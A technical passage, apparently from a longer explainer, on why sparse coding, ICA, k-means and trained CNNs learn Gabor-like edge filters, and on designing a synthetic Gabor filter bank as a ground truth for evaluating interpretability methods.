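A dictionary element is what a coefficient adds to the image, whereas a filter, or receptive field, describes which images make the coefficient large. The two can differ because overlapping elements compete. Olshausen and Field therefore measured each coefficient's response to single spots of light, and the resulting receptive fields closely resembled the elements. They had also run the algorithm on artificial images composed of known patterns, and it recovered those patterns.

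The elements respond to a limited range of frequencies, unlike a perfectly sharp edge, in which phases align across all frequencies. Olshausen and Field attributed this limited range to the structures in natural images, which are localised and oriented but have phases that align only over some frequencies.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) replaces the sparsity penalty with a requirement that the outputs be statistically independent. It assumes that each patch is a mixture x = As of independent sources s, with an unknown mixing matrix A, and looks for filters W whose outputs u = Wx are independent. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

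For example, take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each with the distribution described above (0 in 90% of patches, otherwise +1 or −1). Now form two mixtures:

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The mixtures are uncorrelated and have the same variances as the sources, so PCA cannot distinguish the two pairs. But the mixtures are not independent, because whenever only one source is active, both mixtures are nonzero and equal in magnitude. They are also less sparse, with a kurtosis of 3.5 compared with 7 for the sources. When sources are sparse, searching for independent outputs can therefore lead to the same filters as searching for sparse ones.

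Bell and Sejnowski used an ICA algorithm called infomax. It passes each output through the logistic function y = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and then maximizes the joint entropy of the squeezed outputs. Their update rule is

change in W ∝ [1 + (1 − 2y)uᵀ] W

where 1 at the start of the bracket stands for the identity matrix. On average the weights stop changing when (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ averages to zero for every pair of different outputs. If 2yᵢ − 1 were simply proportional to uᵢ, this would only require the outputs to be uncorrelated. The logistic function is curved, so the condition also depends on statistics beyond covariance. This curve suits sparse sources in particular, and Bell and Sejnowski cautioned that it was not fully understood when the algorithm might fail to find an independent solution.

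Bell and Sejnowski (1997) trained an independent component analysis (ICA) network on 17,595 whitened patches of 12×12 pixels, taken from four scenes with trees and leaves. Most of the 144 resulting filters were localised and oriented, and some resembled Gabor functions. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 4.5 for ZCA filters and 3.74 for PCA filters on the same patches. Training from random starting weights, or without whitening, gave similar filters but took much longer.

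Bell and Sejnowski's ICA filters had mostly high frequencies, unlike Olshausen and Field's elements. The ICA dictionary elements (the columns of A) looked like edges that crossed the whole patch. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen and Field's filtered photographs, the elements became localised Gabor-like patches at several scales. Image preparation therefore caused part of the difference between the two results, so the frequencies and sizes of learned filters are weaker evidence about natural scenes than the presence of oriented edges is.

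### K-means on patches

Even k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, can find edges. It starts with K patterns called centroids and assigns each image patch to the nearest one. It then replaces each centroid with the average of its assigned patches, and repeats these two steps until the centroids stop changing. If the centroids are treated as a dictionary, this is the sparsest possible code, because each patch uses exactly one element.

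Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, applied k-means to patches from CIFAR-10, the set of very small photographs that Bertoni and colleagues used. They first standardised each patch's brightness and contrast. When they also whitened the patches, the centroids became sharply localised filters, very similar to those from sparse autoencoders and other methods they tried. Without whitening, k-means did not produce such filters. Distances between unwhitened patches depend mainly on low frequencies, so the algorithm groups patches by their coarse pattern of light and dark.

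Whitening mattered less for the sparse autoencoders, whose training also keeps their units' average activation low. They learned somewhat Gabor-like filters from the raw patches too. Edge filters therefore do not depend on one particular objective or optimization method. A linear classifier that used the edge-like k-means features reached 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any previously published result on that dataset.

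### Noise with the same power spectrum

If edges cause filters to become localised, localised filters should disappear when the input has the power spectrum of photographs but no edges. This can be shown mathematically for Gaussian noise, because its covariance describes it completely. Once whitening has removed the correlations, the noise has the same distribution in every direction. Rotating a set of ICA filters therefore leaves their outputs exactly as independent as before, and rotating a sparse-coding dictionary leaves its average loss unchanged. Neither objective favours localised edges, so the resulting filters depend on the starting weights and on chance patterns in the sample. Any consistent edges that a method reported in such noise would have to be produced by the method itself.

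Researchers have tested the same point in networks trained with labels. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that networks with two fully connected layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, developed localised receptive fields when the synthetic inputs had sharp edges. Gaussian inputs with the same covariances gave very different receptive fields, although prediction accuracy was only slightly lower.

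*On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) carries out a similar test with data modelled on photographs. Iterative magnitude pruning repeatedly trains a network and removes its smallest weights. In fully connected networks trained on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small images, the surviving weights formed local receptive fields. These fields did not form when the data matched the mean and covariance of ImageNet32 but had no other statistical structure.

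None of these networks had to produce a sparse or independent code. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived equations for how a single nonlinear neuron learns in such a setting. The equations show how statistics beyond covariance drive its weights towards a localised shape, and their predictions also held for networks of many neurons. Localised filters can therefore form with or without an explicit sparsity penalty, but in all of these experiments they formed only when the input was non-Gaussian.

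### Comparison with the visual cortex

A more demanding test is whether the learned filters have the same range of shapes as real receptive fields. Ringach (2002, *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*) measured simple cells in the primary visual cortex of macaque monkeys. He presented a rapid random sequence of gratings and calculated how strongly each cell's firing correlated with each grating. He then summed the gratings, weighted by these correlations, to map each cell's receptive field. Very small eye movements can corrupt such a map, so he kept only 70 of 107 measurements.

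Ringach fitted a Gabor function to each map by least squares and summarised its shape with two numbers. In the notation of the Gabor formula given earlier, they are

n_x = σ/λ
n_y = σ/(γλ)

The values n_x and n_y measure the width and length of the envelope in wavelengths. They do not change if the filter moves, turns, changes phase or grows uniformly, so they depend only on its shape. Round blobs have values near zero, and filters with several long stripes have large ones. For the small Gabor filter computed earlier, with λ = 4, σ = 1 and γ = 1, both values are 0.25. Its distance from the origin in a plot of n_x against n_y is 0.35, compared with a median of 0.43 for Ringach's cells.

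The Gabor function described most cells well, and the cells lay roughly along a single curve from blobs to filters with several stripes. Ringach then made the same plot for one published set of ICA filters and one set of sparse-coding receptive fields. Both sets had more stripes than the real cells. Nearly all the ICA filters had the same shape and differed only in position, angle and size. Neither set contained many of the blob-like fields with weak orientation preference that are common in the monkey.

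The phases agreed somewhat better. The macaque cells' phases clustered around those of symmetric stripes (ψ near 0° or 180°) and edges (ψ near 90° or 270°), and the cells most selective for orientation and frequency tended towards the edge phases. The sparse-coding fields also favoured edges. Earlier studies of cats had found no such clustering, and Ringach could not rule out that the two species differ.

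He did not think the mismatch in shape refuted either theory. The predicted filters depend on which images researchers choose, how they prepare them, which algorithm they use, and whether they train on still pictures or video. He also questioned the use of squared error, which is a poor measure of how similar two images look to a person.

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the missing shapes to the sparsity penalty. Penalties such as log(1 + z²) keep most coefficients small but allow many to be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed cost β for every nonzero coefficient, whatever its size:

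E = ½ Σ [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]² + β · (number of nonzero coefficients)

If an element has length 1, using it with coefficient a can reduce the error term by at most a²/2. It is worth using only if this reduction exceeds β, so coefficients smaller than √(2β) should not occur. In their simulation β was 0.31, so the limit was 0.79, and the observed gap in the coefficients was close to this prediction. There are usually too many possible sets of active elements to find the best one exactly, so their network used an approximation.

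Rehn and Sommer trained their network and a version of Olshausen and Field's model on the same kind of whitened 16×16 patches. Both dictionaries had three times as many elements as a patch has pixels, so dictionary size cannot explain the difference in results. Olshausen and Field's model again produced mainly edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer's network also produced blobs and filters with many stripes, and its distribution of envelope shapes closely matched that of 146 macaque cells Ringach had measured. Its filters clustered more strongly at perfect symmetry and perfect asymmetry than the real cells did. Rehn and Sommer attributed the wider variety to the small number of elements active for any one patch, so that each element learns from a small and closely matched set of patches.

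The agreement is partly due to tuning. For each model, Rehn and Sommer tried values of β over several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose receptive fields best matched the monkey data. Both models were tuned this way, so comparing them is still informative, and spot checks suggested that small changes to β made little difference. But the match does not show that a fixed penalty per active element would have predicted the shapes of the cells' receptive fields if β had been chosen without the monkey data.

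## Why training on classification leads to similar filters

The objectives of sparse coding and ICA explicitly favour sparse or independent outputs. An image classifier is trained only to reduce its classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training does this by repeatedly making small changes to all the weights, including the first layer's. Each change to a first-layer filter is a weighted sum of patches from the training images, which is one reason the filters reflect the statistics of those images.

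### The first-layer gradient

Let x_p be the list of pixel values in the patch at position p, and let w_k be the filter of unit k, with bias b_k. Before the ReLU, the unit computes

z_k(p) = w_k · x_p + b_k

The gradient of the loss L with respect to w_k lists how fast L changes as each weight increases. The filter affects the loss only through the values z_k(p), and raising one weight changes z_k(p) in proportion to the pixel under that weight. The chain rule therefore gives

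∂L/∂w_k = Σ δ_k(p) x_p, with δ_k(p) = ∂L/∂z_k(p)

where the sum runs over every position in every image of the current batch. The number δ_k(p) is the error signal. It is negative if a stronger response at that position would lower the loss, and positive if it would raise the loss. It is zero wherever the ReLU outputs zero, because a small change there has no effect on the rest of the network. Gradient descent then changes the filter by −η Σ δ_k(p) x_p, where η is the learning rate.

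Suppose a filter covers three pixels in a row, its weights are all zero, and a positive bias keeps the unit active on every patch. Suppose also that the loss would fall if the unit responded more to bright-to-dark edges and less to uniform patches.

| Patch | Error signal | Contribution to the update |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 1 | −1 | 9, 9, 1 |
| 9, 1, 1 | −1 | 9, 1, 1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | +1 | −9, −9, −9 |
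| 1, 1, 1 | +1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Sum | | 8, 0, −8 |

With η = 1/8, the weights become 1, 0, −1, the same as a row of the toy edge filter. If all four error signals had been −1, the sum would have been 28, 20, 12, and the filter would mostly measure brightness. The patches come from the images, and the labels and the rest of the network determine the sign and size of each patch's contribution to the sum.

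Each update is a linear combination of the patches. If every training image is greyscale but stored as three identical colour channels, each update is the same for red, green and blue, so any difference between a filter's red and green weights keeps its random initial value. The formula has the same form in deeper layers, but the previous layer's activations replace the pixels, and these activations change during training.

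### Learning speed and weight decay

Patterns with high variance in the patches also tend to enter the filters faster. The simplest case is a single linear filter w that training adjusts, with squared error, to match the outputs of a target filter w*. If the patches have mean zero and covariance matrix C, the average update is

change in w = η C (w* − w)

Along a principal component with variance v, each step shrinks the remaining gap by a factor of 1 − ηv. For the ring of four pixels whose principal components had variances 2.25, 0.75 and 0.25, ten steps at η = 0.1 give the following progress:

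| Component | Variance | Share of the target learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 | 92% |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.25 | 22% |

Because the power spectrum of photographs falls as 1/f², this linear filter would learn a pattern with twice the frequency about four times more slowly. These rates are only a rough guide to how a classifier learns, because a classifier is nonlinear and its error signals change during training.

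Many training procedures add weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With decay strength κ, the update becomes

new w_k = (1 − ηκ) w_k − η Σ δ_k(p) x_p

A component that the patches reinforce can settle where the two terms balance, while one that they never reinforce only shrinks. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* trained its CIFAR-10 networks for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with κ = 0.0005, momentum, and a learning rate that started at 0.01 and fell tenfold every 100 epochs. Momentum carries over part of each update to the next steps, which here makes the total effect of each update about ten times larger. Under this schedule, an unreinforced component of an ordinary filter would end at about 11% of its starting size. Weight decay can thus remove much of the random noise from a filter, though a short or weak schedule leaves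 more of it.

None of this confines a filter to one part of the patch, because covariance alone cannot favour localised filters. The ReLU may help localise them. A unit receives error signals only from patches that activate it, so if its starting weights respond slightly more to a vertical edge on the left, patches with such edges have more influence on its next update. For Gaussian patches with mean zero, this selection adds little, because the average of all patches whose dot product with the filter w exceeds a threshold is proportional to Cw, a smoothed copy of the filter. For real photographs, the average also depends on the shapes of the edges. This fits the experiments with synthetic inputs in which localised filters formed only when the input was non-Gaussian.

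### Properties of the training images in the filters

In *Scratching the Surface*, Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues (2026) used first-layer filters to learn about the images a network had trained on. They found that the sharpness, noisiness and colour distribution of the images were prominent in the filters of several standard convolutional networks, across a number of datasets. Their simple mathematical justification rests on first-layer updates being less complex than those in deeper layers.

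The gradient formula suggests how the filters could acquire each property. Blurred images contain little fine detail, so their patches add little of it to the updates. Independent noise in every pixel adds the same variance to all patterns, so fine, irregular patterns become a larger part of each update. If most colours in a dataset lie between orange and blue, patches will vary more along that contrast than along others.

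However, the images do not always explain why a filter is smooth or noisy. If the error signals are weak, the updates are small and the random starting weights remain visible. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* suggests that this may be why the filters of conv2d0 are messy. Anyone who infers noise in the dataset from a noisy filter therefore has to rule out incomplete training.

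### Training with random labels

Random labels contain no information about what the images show, so any regularity in filters trained on them must come from the images, the architecture or the training procedure. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that such training aligns the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights with that of the inputs. When all variances differ, alignment means that the two matrices have the same principal components. They assumed that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and that the distribution of starting weights favours no direction.

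The proof uses symmetry. Reversing the sign of every input along one principal component leaves both the Gaussian distribution of inputs and the distribution of starting weights unchanged. Random labels are independent of the inputs, and remain so after the reversal. The distribution of trained weights must therefore stay the same, which is possible only if weights along different components are uncorrelated. This argument holds for any number of label classes and any learning rate.

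Photographs are not Gaussian, so Maennel and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10. In a small network with 256 convolutional filters, the weights stayed nearly aligned with the covariance of the image patches throughout training, and far from aligned with a random set of directions, whether the labels were real or random. For real labels, they argue that this happens because a patch of, say, 3×3 pixels contains almost no information about the class of the whole image. They used no weight decay, so the alignment does not depend on it.

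Maennel and colleagues trained 70 wide residual networks on random labels, each with 64 first-layer filters of 5×5 pixels. The main components of all these filters together looked like principal components of the image patches, or like mixtures of a few of them, though individual filters showed no obvious resemblance.

They also found that as the variance of the patches along a component increases, the variance of the weights along it first rises and then falls. They suggested, without a formal argument, that the weights' variance rises because a larger variance in the data acts like a larger learning rate, and falls because training keeps the weights of the largest components smaller so that these components don't dominate the layer's output. Since the largest components of photographs have low frequencies, this might help explain why many learned filters prefer intermediate frequencies.

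To test whether this structure is useful, they trained networks on random labels and then continued training on other images. The second stage usually went faster than training from scratch, even after they rescaled the weights to remove the effect of their size. In a small network, drawing new first-layer filters at random with the learned covariance gave almost the same benefit. They also calculated starting weights from the images alone for all three convolutional layers of a small network. Its test accuracy after 100 training steps was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%.

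### The average gradient outer product

Where Maennel and colleagues compared the weights with the images, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, compared them with the network's sensitivity to the images. Let g(p) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to patch p, which lists how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If W has one filter in each row, they propose that after training

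WᵀW ∝ Σ g(p) g(p)ᵀ

where the sum runs over all patches of all training images. The right-hand side, divided by the number of images, is the average gradient outer product. It has a row and a column for each pixel of the patch, and an entry is large if the output tends to be sensitive to both pixels at once. The corresponding entry of WᵀW is the product of the weights at those two pixels, summed over all filters. The formula therefore says that the filters emphasise the patterns in a patch that most affect the output.

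Beaglehole and colleagues calculated both sides for networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and in many layers of other networks. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area, raised the correlation. Larger patches lowered it slightly.

Part of this agreement follows from the chain rule. The output depends on a patch p only through the filters, so g(p) equals Wᵀe(p), where e(p) is the gradient of the output with respect to the units' values before the ReLU. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore Wᵀ[Σ e(p) e(p)ᵀ]W, which is proportional to WᵀW whenever the matrix in brackets is proportional to the identity. The comparison with untrained networks therefore matters, and Beaglehole and colleagues found lower correlations in randomly initialised ResNets than in trained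 ones. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) had earlier reported closer agreement in settings where other researchers argue that networks learn features, such as starting weights near zero.

They also proved the formula for one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under certain conditions on the network. After this step, every filter is a multiple of the same pattern, the sum of all patches weighted by their labels. The proof therefore covers only the start of training and does not apply to a layer with many different filters.

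Beaglehole and colleagues tested whether the gradients could produce edge detectors without a neural network. They used kernel machines, which make predictions from weighted similarities to the training examples. They fitted one with a fixed measure of similarity between patches, calculated the average gradient outer product of its predictions, reweighted the patches with the resulting matrix, and repeated the process. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the main components of the matrix resembled edge detectors, and on other datasets they often resembled Gabor filters of various orientations. Accuracy on SVHN rose from 81.4% to 85.0%, slightly above the 84.5% of a comparable convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 67.7% to 68.0%, so the learned patterns need not help much with classification.

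The edge-like components are weaker evidence than they seem, because plain PCA on image patches also produces oriented gratings. On a 3×3 grid, one of the sizes used, a grating can look the same as an edge filter.

A related problem affects the studies of both Maennel and Beaglehole. As with decorrelation, many different sets of filters share the same covariance or the same matrix WᵀW. On the ring of four pixels, for example, consider these two layers:

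```
small edge filters       gratings
 1  -1   0   0           1   0  -1   0
 0   1  -1   0           0   1   0  -1
 0   0   1  -1           1  -1   1  -1
-1   0   0   1
```

The layer of local edge filters and the layer of gratings that cover the whole patch have exactly the same WᵀW, with 2 on the diagonal, −1 for neighbouring pixels and 0 for opposite ones. A method that used only this matrix could not tell the two layers apart. The two studies explain which patterns the layer as a whole emphasises, but not why its individual filters look like Gabor functions.

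### What the images determine and what the task determines

If only the images mattered, changing the task would not change the filters. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) offers the broadest comparison, with 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 public networks, trained for ten tasks on 16 kinds of image, including X-rays and seismic data. Apart from degenerate filters, the distributions of shapes depended little on the task or the kind of image. However, the collection covers all layers, not just the first, and shapes can't differ much on a 3×3 grid.

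*An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports that a network trained from scratch on artworks had the same kind of low-level filters as one trained on ImageNet, although its later layers were much harder to interpret. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025) reports that frozen depthwise filters work well on datasets other than the one they were trained on. The images could explain the similarity, since photographs and paintings both contain surfaces and edges, but so could the tasks, if recognising objects and recognising artistic styles both require edges.

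Changing the training objective can change the balance between colour and edges in the first layer, even when the architecture stays the same. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet without human labels, by repeatedly grouping images according to the network's own outputs and using the groups as labels. On ordinary colour images, most of the first-layer filters captured only colour, whereas many filters in the normally trained AlexNet are black-and-white gratings. When the same method was used on images processed with a Sobel filter (a simple, fixed edge detector), the first-layer filters acted like edge detectors, but the preprocessing had already removed the colour and emphasised the edges.

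The task has a larger influence when some feature of the images predicts the label. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers trained networks on images that contained fine, high-frequency features. The networks tended to learn these features if they predicted the class, although people would hardly use them to recognise objects. The error signals for such a feature have a consistent sign, so its contributions to the gradient add up even if its variance is small.

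In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) filtered some frequencies out of the images in SVHN and CIFAR-10, keeping the labels the same and the objects visible. Networks trained on one version sometimes did much worse on another, with gaps in accuracy of up to 28%. The experiment tested whole networks, so the dependence on particular frequencies may not lie in the first layer.

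### Networks with built-in Gabor filters

Researchers can also test how much a classifier needs its own filters by replacing them with Gabor filters and training the rest of the network. *Gabor Layers* trained the filters' wavelength, phase, envelope and strength, but fixed their angles at even intervals. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Standard | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|
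| MNIST | LeNet | 99.36 | 99.03 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 96.62 | 96.70 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 96.52 | 96.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.03 | 91.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 77.68 | 76.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 46.48 | 45.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 67.54 | 64.49 |

The Gabor version was less accurate in six of the seven cases, usually by about one percentage point or less. The largest loss, 3.05 points, was in a VGG16 network with Gabor filters in its first three layers, while the other architectures had them only in the first layer. Each Gabor layer ended with a trained step that mixed the filters' outputs, so the network could combine them into some other responses.

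In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) put fixed Gabor filters at the front of ResNet50, a standard classifier. They drew the filters' parameters at random from distributions measured in primate visual cortex. Half of the 512 channels imitated simple cells and half imitated complex cells. They added random noise to each channel, like the variability of real neurons, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet.

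The standard ResNet50 classified 75.6% of ordinary test images correctly, and the modified network 71.7%. Removing the noise raised the modified network's accuracy by 2.6 points, so noise accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. Drawing the Gabor parameters from uniform distributions instead of the biological ones lowered accuracy by only another 0.5 points, but leaving out the high-frequency filters lowered it by 4.7. A suitable range of frequencies therefore mattered much more for accuracy than an exact match to the cortex.

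Under adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to cause a wrong answer, the modified network's accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 16.4% for the standard network, although much of this gain depended on the noise. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) also used fixed filter banks, in particular Gabor filters, in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*. On test images unlike the training images, their networks were around 20–35% more accurate than networks with ordinary trained filters. They attribute this to the fixed filters making it harder for the network to rely on shortcuts such as texture.

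These experiments show that Gabor filters are sufficient for good classification, but many other sets of filters might be too. For example, a layer could have 49 filters of 7×7 pixels, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, along with the negative of each. After the ReLU, subtracting each negative's output from its partner's gives back the original dot product, and weighted sums of the 49 dot products can reproduce the output of any 7×7 filter on a greyscale image. Even 49 random filters would almost always be independent in this way. In practice the choice of filters does matter, since Yosinski and colleagues found that random early filters did worse than trained ones, but many sets of filters other than Gabor filters could also do better than random ones.

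To test whether the Gabor form is optimal, researchers would have to compare it with other smooth, oriented filters, such as derivatives of a Gaussian. The existing accuracy figures are slight evidence that it isn't optimal. An ordinary convolutional layer can learn Gabor filters if they reduce the loss most, but the unrestricted networks usually learned somewhat different filters and were more accurate on ordinary images. Different filters may be best for resisting attacks or handling unfamiliar images.

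## Building a synthetic Gabor bank and defining the correct answer

The design of a Gabor bank determines how much its filters differ from one another, which attributes a method could find, and how large an error counts as a failure.

### The specification

Dey and colleagues used the following bank to compare four methods for finding tuning dimensions.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of filters | 28 |
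| Size and stride | 7×7 pixels, stride 2 |
| Frequency 1/λ | 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel |
| Angle θ | 0° to 90° |
| Phase ψ | −90° to 90° |
| Envelope | σ = 2, γ = 1 |
| Colour | same weights for red, green and blue |
| Sampling | uniform at random, with a fixed seed |

**Size and envelope.** The filter extends 3 pixels from its centre along each axis. The envelope falls to exp(−9/8), or about 0.32 of its peak, at the middle of each edge and to about 0.11 at the corners. The grid therefore cuts the stripes off before they fade out, but only about 2% of the uncut filter's squared weight lies outside it.

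Because of the cut, the filter's weights at θ = 0, ψ = 0 and 0.25 cycles per pixel add up to −0.99 instead of roughly zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the filter outputs −0.99 for a uniformly white patch and at most 4.63 for any patch. Most of the variance in photographs comes from coarse changes in brightness, so even this small response to uniform brightness can add an unplanned brightness dimension to the activations unless the experimenter subtracts each filter's average weight from its weights.

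**Frequency.** The range of 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel corresponds to wavelengths of 5 to 3.3 pixels. The highest frequency is 1.5 times the lowest, a span of about 0.58 octave. Because σ stays at 2, a higher frequency puts more stripes under the same envelope instead of shrinking the whole filter. In the notation Ringach used for macaque cells, n_x and n_y both run from 0.4 to 0.6. The filters therefore lie 0.57 to 0.85 from the origin of his plot, compared with a median of 0.43 for his cells, so they have more stripes than a typical simple cell.

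**Angle and phase.** The bank's orientations span 90°, half of the possible range, because orientations repeat after 180°. The stripes go from vertical through one diagonal to horizontal, and no filter prefers the other diagonal. The phases run from an edge of one polarity, through a bright line at ψ = 0, to an edge of the opposite polarity, so the bank has no dark-line filters. A filter's exact negative has a phase 180° away, which means only filters at the two ends of the phase range could have one in the bank, but trained layers usually contain many pairs of filters that are nearly negatives of each other.

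Random sampling avoids a regular pattern that a method might exploit, but 28 filters are a small sample for three parameters. The angles are about 3° apart on average, while the largest gap in a random draw averages about 12°. Two parameters can also be correlated by chance, and a given pair has a correlation stronger than 0.37 in about one draw in twenty. If a method merged frequency and angle in such a bank, the merger might reflect a real correlation between them in that draw. A fixed seed lets others rebuild the bank, but repeating the test with several seeds would show whether the result depends on the draw.

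A grid would remove these chance correlations, and one with seven angles, two frequencies and two phases would also have 28 filters. The networks in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* used a partial grid, with eight evenly spaced rotations of each learned filter. Perona warns in *Deformable kernels for early vision* that a filter set with coarsely sampled orientations handles some directions better than others, so a grid needs enough angles to avoid this.

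**Stride.** At stride 2, a vertical grating with a wavelength of 4 pixels moves half a cycle between neighbouring positions, so a unit's response changes sign from one position to the next. Sampling every two pixels also gives some frequencies in the bank the same spatial pattern. For example, before any ReLU, a unit's responses to vertical gratings of 0.2 and 0.3 cycles per pixel vary across positions in the same way and differ only in strength. This affects methods that compare positions, but not those that use one activation vector at a time.

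Each unit has equal weights in all three colour channels, so it responds to the sum of red, green and blue. A boundary between a red and a green of equal total brightness produces no response, so the bank cannot test whether a method finds colour contrasts.

**Images.** Dey and colleagues sampled a layer's activations by passing a million random ImageNet photographs through it and taking one activation vector per photograph, at a random position away from the border. Power in photographs falls with spatial frequency f roughly as 1/f², so there is about 2.25 times as much power at 0.2 cycles per pixel as at 0.3. The activations of low-frequency units therefore vary more, even if all filters have the same norm. Gratings with known parameters would avoid this imbalance, but they would not test how well a method works with the statistics of photographs.

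Anyone rebuilding the bank also has to decide whether to put a ReLU after it. Dey and colleagues do not say whether they did. One of their methods, non-negative matrix factorization, cannot take negative inputs, which suggests they did.

### How different the filters are

The cosine similarity between filters shows how hard they are to tell apart. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their arguments plus half the cosine of their sum. The sum term usually oscillates so fast under the envelope that it nearly cancels. Ignoring it, and ignoring the borders of the grid, two filters with the same envelope have the similarity

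s ≈ exp(−σ²d²/4) · cos(ψ₁ − ψ₂)

where d measures how far apart their waves are. For equal angles d = 2π|f₁ − f₂|, and for equal frequencies d = 4πf · sin(|θ₁ − θ₂|/2). With σ = 2, the factor σ²/4 is 1. The table compares the formula with sums over the actual 7×7 weights, for filters of equal phase.

| Pair of filters | Formula | Grid, ψ = 0 | Grid, ψ = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies 0.2 and 0.3, both at θ = 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
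| Frequencies 0.2 and 0.3, both at θ = 45° | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Angles 0° and 45°, frequency 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Angles 0° and 90°, frequency 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Angles 0° and 90°, frequency 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Angles 0° and 90°, frequency 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

The formula works well except for filters at right angles, where the sum term is as large as the difference term. The two terms cancel exactly at ψ = 90° and add at ψ = 0, where the similarity at the lowest frequency is twice what the formula predicts.

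Filters at the two ends of the frequency range are still quite alike. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, turning a filter by 23° changes it as much as changing its frequency from one end of the range to the other. When one parameter varies over its full range and the others stay fixed, the formula gives a mean squared distance from the average filter of about 6% of a filter's squared length for frequency, 44% for angle and 59% for phase. So the designers' choice of ranges makes frequency a much weaker source of variation than angle or phase, at least in the weights.

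### Three meanings of the correct answer

"The structure of the bank" can mean the filters themselves, their parameters, or directions in activation space.

The filters are 28 lists of 49 weights, so a method that recovers them has to return pixel patterns. The parameters are 28 sets of three numbers, plus the fixed values of σ and γ. Someone could recover the filters accurately without noticing that a formula generates them, or recover all the angles and miss the envelope.

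Directions in activation space are lists of 28 numbers, one per unit. They describe how the units' responses vary together from image to image, and this depends on the images as well as the filters. If G has one filter in each row and C is the covariance matrix of the image patches, the covariance matrix of the activations before any ReLU is

G C Gᵀ

Changing the photographs changes C, which can change the principal components even if every filter and parameter stays the same. An answer key for this kind of test therefore has to specify the images too.

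A tuning dimension belongs to this last meaning because it is an attribute of the stimulus. The experimenter sets the angle of each filter, but the method tests for the effect of changing the angle of an edge in the image. The two are related, because each unit responds most to edges near its own angle, but it is possible to find one without the other.

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that the tuning of the units determines all the distances between activation vectors, but different sets of units can produce the same distances. For example, rotating all the activation vectors together changes what each unit responds to but preserves the distances. A method that uses only these distances therefore cannot recover the individual filters.

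### Phase fills a plane

Let g_ψ be a filter with phase ψ, and keep its angle, frequency and envelope fixed. Because cos(a + ψ) = cos a · cos ψ − sin a · sin ψ, and because the filter at ψ = 90° contains cos(a + 90°) = −sin a, every phase is a mixture of two filters:

g_ψ = cos ψ · g₀ + sin ψ · g₉₀

For instance, the filter at 45° is 0.71 · g₀ + 0.71 · g₉₀. The equation holds at each pixel, so it remains exact on a 7×7 grid. As ψ runs through 360°, the filter traces a closed curve, very nearly a circle, in the plane spanned by g₀ and g₉₀. At θ = 0, their lengths differ by about 1%.

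Two filters related in this way form a quadrature pair. Freeman and Adelson (1991) used such pairs in *The design and use of steerable filters* to adjust a filter's phase continuously by changing only the weights used to mix the two filters.

The same mathematics applies to activations before a ReLU. As a grating slides sideways, each unit's response is a constant times the cosine of the grating's phase plus another constant times its sine. The activation vector therefore moves around an ellipse in a plane, and we need two directions to describe its position. If the variance is equal in all directions in the plane, PCA can return any two perpendicular axes in that plane.

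A single axis in this plane captures only part of the variation in phase. Moving from one end of the axis to the other reduces an edge's contrast to zero, then restores it to full with the opposite polarity. The intermediate phases, where the edge would become a line, lie off the axis.

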